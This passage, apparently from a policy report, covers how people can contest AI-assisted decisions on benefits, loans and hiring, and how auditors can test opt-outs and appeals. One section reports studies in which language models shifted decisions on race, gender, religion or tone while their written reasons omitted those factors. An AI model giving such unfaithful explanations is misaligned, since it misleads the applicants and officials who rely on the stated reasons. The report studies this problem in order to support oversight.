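The second system would catch only some mistakes. If the first model refused 100 valid claims, the second might approve 60, and an official would review those. The other 40 would get no extra check. Two models trained on similar text may share many errors, so the agency should also review a random sample of the claims that both refuse.

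The six practices cover the life of the system. Before building anything, the agency and vendor assess possible harm and decide who may contest what (*ex-ante safeguards*). They then let claimants dispute the design (*agonistic development*). For example, disabled claimants might object to treating a missed appointment as evidence that someone can work. *Quality assurance during development* includes trials with claimants and officials. *Quality assurance after deployment* uses appeals and corrections to find recurring faults. Throughout, the agency trains staff and informs claimants (*risk mitigation*) and gives outside bodies access (*third-party oversight*).

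Alfrink and colleagues suggest easing the burden that appeals place on individuals by letting people speak live with decision makers, use representatives, and act together as groups. They also recognise that developers might use an appeal process to excuse careless design, and would require an account of the choices that led to the dispute.

The framework is not yet proven in practice, since many of the papers behind it report no tested intervention and Alfrink and colleagues did not try it on a real system. It also refers to "system developers" as one group, but in the benefits example the model developer could publish error rates, the vendor could build the correction screen, and the agency would have to arrange the conversations. Their contracts should state who does each job, because otherwise each may assume that another will do it.

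### When a model's reasons are not the real ones

Researchers call a model's explanation *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its output. A language model can write a fluent explanation of any recommendation, but the explanation may not be faithful. Someone who relies on an unfaithful explanation to appeal may disprove every stated reason without addressing the real one.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models the same CVs with different signals of race and gender, and told them not to discriminate. In one test, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10–11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the demographic signal for 63 CVs, but its written reasoning for these CVs never acknowledged race or gender.

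Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, developed an automated search for such hidden influences. Their software proposes a factor that might affect decisions, creates pairs of applications that differ in that factor, and checks whether decisions shift consistently in one direction. If they do, and the model cites the factor in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed, the software reports it. The researchers found hidden influences in all seven models they tested on hiring, loans and university admissions.

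Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. It rejected one because of the applicant's debt-to-income ratio and approved the other, writing that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. The applications were artificial, the edits made to them may have changed more than the intended factor, and a factor missing from a model's explanation can be legitimate. But a rejected applicant who read only the stated reasons would not have known to question the influence of religion or tone.

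Explanations from models still contain useful information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked other models to predict how a model would answer a slightly changed question, first without its explanation and then with it. They measured the improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

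If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30% of the possible improvement (0.09 / 0.30). Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. 5–15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong. An agency might accept that rate when it studies the system as a whole, but a claimant has only one explanation and cannot tell whether it is misleading.

Rastogi's experiment comes closer to what happens in an appeal. Rastogi had small models choose between quiz options and describe what information a rejected option lacked, then added the missing fact and asked again. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the information was already there. In one set of tests, adding the fact made the model switch to the rejected option more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The difference was not statistically significant with three other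 models or with more options. So if a model recommends refusing a claim because a doctor's letter is missing, the claimant cannot assume that sending one will change the recommendation.

Training models to explain themselves faithfully might help, but *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the methods remain limited. Vendors can also design systems to rely less on these explanations. The model could extract facts from the file, such as a monthly income of €320, and record the page where each appears. Ordinary software could then compare the income with the eligibility limit. The reason for a refusal would be the rule the software applied, and the claimant could check the extracted figure. If a decision requires judgement, an official should write the reasons from the evidence before reading the model's.

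Model developers can also remove some influences directly. Karvonen and Marks found patterns corresponding to race and gender inside four open models, and neutralised them while the models ran. This typically reduced measured bias to under 1%, and always to below 2.5%. General test scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The developer is in the best position to make this change, because a customer that rents a model usually can't, and applicants could hardly ask for it.

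### Agents and people who never agreed to deal with them

An AI agent carries out tasks for its user, often by contacting other people. Suppose a homeowner's agent emails five plumbers for quotes, misreads one reply and drops that plumber. The plumber has lost work because of a system they never chose, and the homeowner has no process for handling appeals.

Anthropic requires agents that communicate directly with "external users" to disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of a chat or in the product's interface. This rule clearly covers a customer in a shop's chat window, but whether it covers a plumber who receives an email from an agent is less clear. Anthropic also prohibits using its models to convince people that they are dealing with a human. OpenAI tells users of its ChatGPT agent not to automate decisions in sensitive areas without human involvement, but this would seldom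 apply to choosing a plumber.

Disclosure lets people walk away, but they may lose the job if they do. Developers could protect them better through an agent's default settings. The agent could disclose whom it represents and how to reach that person, stop contacting anyone who objects, and ask its user before rejecting an offer. It could also keep the original messages so that the user could check its interpretation if someone disputes it. Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do, but this helps the plumber only if they can find out who the user is.

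### Costs, gaming and fraud

A deployer can limit the time spent on human review by reviewing only the recommendations that go against a claimant. If an agency receives 10,000 claims and the model recommends refusing or reducing 2,000, reviewing those at 15 minutes each takes 500 hours instead of 2,500. The agency would still need to sample the approvals, because otherwise it would not notice if the model had learned to approve fraudulent claims.

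Delays can be expensive too. Suppose the system proposes stopping 1,000 payments of €200 a week, and 100 of the proposals are wrong. Delaying all the stops by two weeks costs €360,000 in payments to the 900 people who no longer qualify, or €3,600 for each person the delay protects. If officials can finish their reviews in three days, the cost falls to about €77,000. Quick review is therefore worth paying for, especially when a wrongly stopped payment could make someone lose their home.

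Another objection is that people will use explanations to game the system, which is a risk when a decision depends on something easy to fake. But telling claimants which income the agency recorded doesn't help them forge a payslip, and the agency can verify any correction. If loan applicants learn that a formal tone improves their chances, the lender should stop rewarding tone, since it is a poor predictor of repayment. Alfrink and colleagues suggest that where secrecy is justified, a trusted third party could inspect the system and examine individual disputes.

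Fraud investigations need more secrecy, and Colorado's law excludes many fraud-prevention activities from its protections. Yet Michigan's unemployment system showed that automated fraud accusations can go badly wrong. An agency can keep its detection methods secret and still tell the accused person which payment or document it doubts, let them respond, and have a human decide before it takes any money.

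People could also use AI to send thousands of appeals or requests for human review. The agency could confirm each person's identity and group similar appeals, so that one official examines the shared complaint and applies any correction to everyone affected. Charging a fee would also reduce the number of appeals, but it would deter the people who can least afford it.

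## How can an auditor tell whether refusal is real?

An auditor can test whether people can really refuse an AI system by measuring what happens to those who try. The auditor can also check decisions that nobody challenged to find problems that appeals miss. Written policies and appeal statistics leave out people who never knew they had a choice. Checklists can identify missing safeguards, but one published in 2025 scores a hospital system whose patients cannot appeal higher than a lending system whose applicants can.

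### What to measure

An auditor can turn the conditions for meaningful refusal set out earlier, and the similar ones for appeals, into seven measurements.

| Measurement | How to obtain it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who know about the option | Ask a random sample of affected people | Asking only people who visited the page that describes it |
| Time and steps needed | Time people who have never used the process | Timing staff who know where the form is |
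| Take-up rate by group | Divide users by everyone entitled, group by group | Reporting only the overall rate |
| Waiting time | Compare people who refused with people who did not | Leaving out requests that are still open |
| Outcomes after refusal | Encourage a random group to refuse, and compare results | Comparing people who chose to refuse with everyone else |
| Overturn rate | Divide reversed decisions by all appealed decisions | Treating it as the system's error rate |
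| Time to remedy | Count the days until the person has the money or the job | Stopping the clock when the decision letter goes out |

Open cases can distort the two measures of time. Suppose 100 people win their appeals. The agency pays 60 of them after 10 days, and the other 40 are still waiting after 90 days. The average wait for completed payments would be 10 days, because it leaves out the 40 people still waiting.

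### Why take-up and overturn rates can mislead

An auditor needs to measure how many people know they can opt out of an AI system and how hard it is, as well as how many opt out. Suppose 5% of a lender's applicants opt out of automated assessment. If only 10% knew they could, half of those who knew opted out. If everyone knew, the other 95% either preferred the software or found opting out too difficult.

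*My Taxes Are Too Darn High* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2025) used a field experiment and a quasi-experiment to study why US households protest their property tax bills. Both the money households expected to save and the difficulty of filing significantly affected whether they protested. A low appeal rate could therefore mean that few people had much to gain or that the process deterred people from appealing.

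Some people also leave without using the opt-out. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes an experiment that randomly varied what 4,562 jobseekers were told about how they would be matched with employers. Participation was about a quarter lower among those told that AI would do the matching than among those told that humans would or told nothing about it. An employer's opt-out log would not include the people who withdrew, so an auditor should also count abandoned applications.

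High use of an opt-out doesn't prove that a system is faulty either. The job seekers surveyed by Wang and colleagues valued an opt-out about equally whether the system made many errors or few, so many people might opt out even when the system is accurate.

A high overturn rate is just as hard to interpret on its own. As the Medicare Advantage figures showed, the same rate can come from a process that corrects most mistakes or one that leaves nearly nine in ten uncorrected.

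### Sending test applicants

The most direct test of an opt-out is to use it. Testers apply as an ordinary person would, ask for the human alternative, and record each step, the time it takes and what happens next. In the study of New York employers described earlier, student testers could only look for notices. Submitting applications would also show whether employers honour requests for the human alternative.

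Consumer groups already test privacy opt-outs this way. Consumer Reports' *Mixed Signals* reports that researchers asked 40 well-known retailers not to sell or share their data for targeted advertising. The researchers still got retargeted ads, which appear on other websites after a person views a product, from 12 of them. The other 28 may have complied, or they may have passed on data without producing a visible ad.

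Software can run some of these tests on many websites at once. TechRadar's *Stop selling or sharing my personal information* reports that an audit by the company webXray found that 55% of sites still set advertising cookies after an opt-out.

Hiring and lending are harder to test from outside, because an email confirming "human review" does not prove that anyone read the application. An auditor with access to the deployer's decision records can check whether the model received the application and whether the person who decided saw a score.

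Even a perfect result leaves some uncertainty. Suppose 60 testers opt out and the employer honours every request. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no failures would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

If none of the 60 requests fails, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of requests (3/60 = 5%). If one request fails, the upper limit rises to about 7.7%.

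This calculation assumes that the requests are independent and resemble those of real applicants. Sixty requests sent through one web form on the same morning may all succeed or fail together. An auditor also learns little from requests in fluent English about applicants who need an interpreter, so the audit needs enough testers from each group whose access is in doubt. Testers should send no more applications than necessary, since each one takes recruiters' time away from real applicants.

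### Encouraging a random group to refuse

Test applicants can show whether an employer accepts an opt-out, but few will get far enough in the hiring process to show whether refusing reduces people's chance of a job offer. Comparing real applicants who refused with those who did not is unreliable because the two groups differ. In Jabarian and Henkel's interview experiment in the Philippines, applicants who chose a human interviewer had higher test scores, so they might receive more offers even if the employer penalised their choice.

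In an *encouragement design*, the auditor randomly selects some applicants to receive a clear reminder that they may opt out. Everyone keeps the right to do so and receives the notices that the law requires. Because chance decides who gets the reminder, the two groups should otherwise be alike. The estimated effect of refusing is

difference in offer rates / difference in opt-out rates

Suppose 20% of the reminded applicants opt out, compared with 5% of the others, and 9.4% of the reminded applicants receive offers, compared with 10%. The reminder raises the opt-out rate by 15 percentage points and lowers the offer rate by 0.6 points. If it affects offers only by leading people to opt out, opting out reduces those people's chance of an offer by 0.6/0.15 = 4 percentage points.

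The estimate applies to people whom a reminder can persuade to opt out, who may differ from those who would opt out anyway. It also assumes that the reminder discourages nobody from opting out. People who get the reminder and people who don't should receive the same information about the employer's use of AI, because learning about it can make people withdraw. The auditor should count everyone who received a reminder, including those who then withdrew.

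If a reminder has only a small effect on opt-outs, the auditor needs a very large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop in the offer rate from 10% to 9.4% at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 38,000 applicants in each group. That is about 76,000 in total, more than the 67,056 eligible applications that researchers randomised in the Philippine experiment (*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, 2026). If a better reminder raised opt-outs from 5% to 35%, the same penalty would lower the offer rate by 1.2 points, and about 9,300 applicants per group would be enough.

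Applicants who ask for a human interviewer may get fewer offers because human interviewers are stricter, or because recruiters think less of anyone who asks. To separate these causes, the auditor could randomly hide the request from some of the recruiters who make the final decision. If applicants get more offers when recruiters cannot see their request, the employer is penalising refusal.

The same method can test ways of helping people appeal. Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026), in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, gave some households access to a chatbot that could help with property tax appeals. The share who appealed without hiring an agent rose from 41.4% to 50.5%. The increase was smaller among less-advantaged households, so help that raises overall take-up may widen the gap between groups. The sample was only 645 households, all in one Texas county.

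More help does not always lead to better results. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* describes an experiment in which a law school clinic offered to represent randomly chosen people in appeals over unemployment benefits. The offers had no statistically significant effect on whether claimants won, but delayed cases by about two weeks on average. The study covered 207 cases, according to J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States*, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also tested the effect of being offered a lawyer rather than of having one, since people who received no offer could find representation elsewhere.

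### Checking decisions that nobody appealed

Neither of these tests shows how many wrong decisions people leave unchallenged. To estimate that number, an auditor can take a random sample of unappealed decisions and have qualified reviewers decide them again. Federal auditors did something similar for Medicare Advantage, sampling denials whether or not anyone had appealed them.

The reviewers should not see the system's score or the original result. If the sample contained only refusals, they could guess the result, so the auditor should mix in some approvals. Reviewers also need to contact some of the people concerned, because a wrong refusal can look right when a payslip is missing from the file.

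Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 people appeal, and the agency correctly reverses 400 refusals. Reviewers examine 300 of the 9,000 unappealed refusals and judge 30 of them (10%) to be wrong. That suggests about 900 uncorrected mistakes, so appeals corrected about 400 of 1,300 wrong refusals, or 31%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true share is probably between 24% and 38%. The published Medicare data don't include the error rate among unappealed refusals, which is 10% in this example.

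Reviewers' mistakes can distort the result considerably when wrong decisions are rare. If reviewers catch every wrong refusal but also mark 5% of the correct ones as wrong, a true error rate of only 5.3% would produce the 10% they reported. The auditor could reduce this problem by having two people review each file independently and a third settle disagreements. The auditor could also include some files twice to see how often reviewers contradict themselves.

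### Finding people whom a model will always refuse

Lenders often tell refused applicants how to improve their chances. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, describe *recourse verification*, a method for finding people whom a model will refuse whatever they change. It has four steps:

1. **List the possible changes.** The *action set* contains the changes a person could make to their details. It has to respect links between them. For example, someone who adds two years of account history also becomes two years older.
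2. **List the possible results.** The *reachable set* contains every combination of details the person could have after those changes, including their present details. Software finds one allowed combination after another until none remain.
3. **Query the model.** The auditor asks the model for a decision on each combination.
4. **Classify the person.** If the model approves any combination, the person has recourse. If it refuses all of them and the list is complete, the person has none. If it refuses all of them but the list is incomplete, the method gives no answer.

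Kothari and colleagues illustrate this with a model that uses only two inputs, whether a borrower has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both can change from no to yes, but not back. Of the 150 people in the example, 42 have yes for both, and 27 of those do not repay. The most accurate model refuses these 42 people and approves everyone else. None of the 42 can become younger or erase an earlier application, so none has recourse, including the 15 who would repay.

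The researchers also tested models on real data from 5,842 people with home-equity credit. Of the people whom one type of model refused, 22.3% had no recourse, compared with 31.3% for another type that was about equally accurate. By choosing the first, a lender could give more people a chance to qualify with almost no loss of accuracy.

DiCE, an existing tool for suggesting improvements, gave impossible advice to 42% of the applicants one of these models refused. It found no suggestion for 43%, although about half of those people did have recourse.

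Recourse verification requires no access to the model's inner workings, but it works only when each detail about a person has a limited number of possible values, so incomes must be grouped into bands. It also considers only limits that apply to everyone, so a borrower may have recourse in theory by doubling their savings but be unable to do it. For this reason, Kothari and colleagues recommend the method for flagging harmful models, not for certifying safe ones.

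The decision about a person without recourse may be correct. But telling them to improve their application is pointless, so they depend more on being able to dispute the result or have a human assess them.

### Finding a systemic fault in complaints

A single complaint rarely shows whether a problem affects other people. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) observes that many reporting systems do not deliberately combine complaints, and that these systems seem to have had little impact beyond the reports themselves.

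*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing whether any group files more than its share of complaints. The auditor first needs to know each group's share of all applicants, and then compares it with the group's share of complaints as they arrive.

Suppose people over 60 make up 20% of a lender's applicants and 35% of its complainants. They are over-represented by a factor of 35/20 = 1.75. They may suffer more wrong refusals, or they may simply be readier to complain. If β is the factor by which a group is over-represented, and its complaints per harmed person are at most *b* times the average, then

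relative risk ≥ β / *b*

*Relative risk* is how often a group suffers harm compared with the average applicant. If people over 60 file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harmed person as average, their relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, meaning they suffer harm at least 40% more often than average.

An auditor who checks the figures after every complaint will eventually see an alarming pattern by chance. One version of the test avoids this by working like a series of bets. For each group, the auditor starts with an imaginary €1 and bets that the next complaint will come from that group. The odds are set so that the bet would be fair if the group were over-represented by a chosen factor, such as 1.2.

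For a group that makes up 20% of applicants, a factor of 1.2 corresponds to 24% of complaints. With one possible bet size, the auditor's stake grows by 38% when a complaint comes from the group and shrinks by 12% when it does not. If the group files 24% of complaints, the auditor gains nothing on average (0.24 × 1.38 + 0.76 × 0.88 = 1). If it files 35%, the stake typically grows by about 3% per complaint. The actual test adjusts the bet size as complaints arrive.

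With 115 groups, the auditor raises an alarm when any stake reaches €1,150. The chance that a fair bet ever multiplies the stake by 1,150 is at most 1 in 1,150, so the chance of a false alarm across all 115 groups is at most 10%. In the example, the group that files 35% of complaints would trigger an alarm after roughly 240 complaints.

Dai and colleagues tried the method on 2019 US mortgage data with simulated complaints. They divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and looked for groups that lenders often refused despite healthy debt-to-income ratios. With a factor of 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after about 400 to 640 complaints on average, depending on who complained. The first group it flagged had been refused in this way at least 65% more often than average. With a factor of 1.8, the first alarm took about 4,600 to 16,400 complaints.

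The result depends heavily on who complains. If a group suffers 1.6 times the average harm but files half as many complaints per harmed person, its share of complaints will be 0.8 times its share of applicants, and the test will miss the harm. This could easily happen to people who don't speak the local language or are afraid of losing a benefit. The auditor also needs to know which groups applicants belong to, but the data the plaintiffs obtained in the Workday case did not include ages.

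The method detects unequal harm, so it would also miss a fault that affected every group equally. If a benefits agency miscalculated everyone's income, complaints might rise sharply with no group over-represented. An auditor should also look for sudden increases in complaints and for many people reporting the same mistake.

### Can a checklist measure contestability?

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) offers a much quicker method. An organisation answers a questionnaire about eight properties of its system. It divides the points for each answer by the maximum and multiplies the result by a weight. The sum of these weighted results is the *Contestability Assessment Score*, which ranges from 0 to 1.

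One of their examples is a bank that automates decisions on personal loans. Applicants get brief explanations and can appeal online, but only in English, and appeals often take more than 30 days.

| Property | Points | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 1 of 2 | 0.30 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | 1 of 2 | 0.12 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | 7 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.084 |
| Built-in safeguards | 1 of 1 | 0.12 | 0.120 |
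| Adaptivity | 0 of 2 | 0.10 | 0.000 |
| Auditing | 1 of 2 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | 3 of 10 | 0.07 | 0.021 |
| Explanation quality | 20 of 50 | 0.07 | 0.028 |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | **0.513** |

The paper gives the total as 0.44, but its figures add up to 0.513. Another example, a system that helps radiologists diagnose chest X-rays, scores 0.551, higher than the bank, although patients have no formal appeal process and only clinicians can challenge a result.

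This ranking is possible because the score adds up the properties. A system with full marks for everything except openness and ease of contestation would score 0.81, even if nobody could contest its decisions. The model of appeals described earlier instead multiplies notice, filing and successful review, so if any of them is zero, appeals correct no mistakes.

Explanations also carry more weight than access. Replacing a model that needs separate explanations with one people can understand directly adds 0.15. Ease of contestation, which covers ten practical features such as deadlines, free appeals and help in several languages, adds at most 0.07.

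Different assessors may also score the same system differently. The paper describes built-in safeguards as protection against retaliation in one place and against harmful decisions in another. It gives the bank full marks for these safeguards even though the bank gives no guarantee against retaliation. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the score relies on subjective judgments.

They do not test whether systems that score higher on the questionnaire correct more errors. Someone could test this by scoring several dozen systems, then re-reviewing random samples of each system's decisions to estimate what share of the wrong ones had been corrected. Until then, the questionnaire is more useful for finding gaps, such as a missing appeal deadline, than for ranking systems or deciding which are safe.

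### Who could run these audits?

No single organisation has everything that these audits require.

| Audit | Who could run it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test applicants | Consumer groups, journalists, regulators | The public application process, and ideally the deployer's logs |
| Random encouragement | Deployers working with outside researchers | Control over reminders, and results for every applicant |
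| Re-review of unappealed decisions | Inspectors, ombudsmen, independent auditors | Complete decision records, and permission to contact people |
| Recourse verification | Lenders, software vendors, auditors | Applicants' details, what each one means, and many queries to the model |
| Complaint analysis | Regulators, ombudsmen, unions | Complaints, and the make-up of the whole applicant population |

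Consumer groups could start testing opt-outs soon because they already have volunteers and software for similar work. Consumer Reports (2026) says volunteers across the United States have sent privacy requests for its investigations. Its Permission Slip app, which makes requests on people's behalf, has helped users submit more than two million requests. With users' consent, records from such an app could show how long companies take to respond and how often they demand extra steps.

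Audits that depend on internal data need cooperation or legal powers. *Null Compliance* points out that employers in New York, and the auditors they hire, typically cannot see the vendor's training data or the software behind the tool. A deployer could require this access in its contract with the vendor, but a small employer may have little bargaining power. A regulator could require every vendor to provide it.

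Auditors also need some independence from the organisations they examine. An employer that chooses and pays its auditor could ask for a test it expects to pass, or keep a bad result private. A regulator could reduce these risks by assigning the auditor, approving the sampling plan beforehand and requiring publication whatever the result. It could also require the deployer to correct every wrong decision the auditor finds, without waiting for an appeal.
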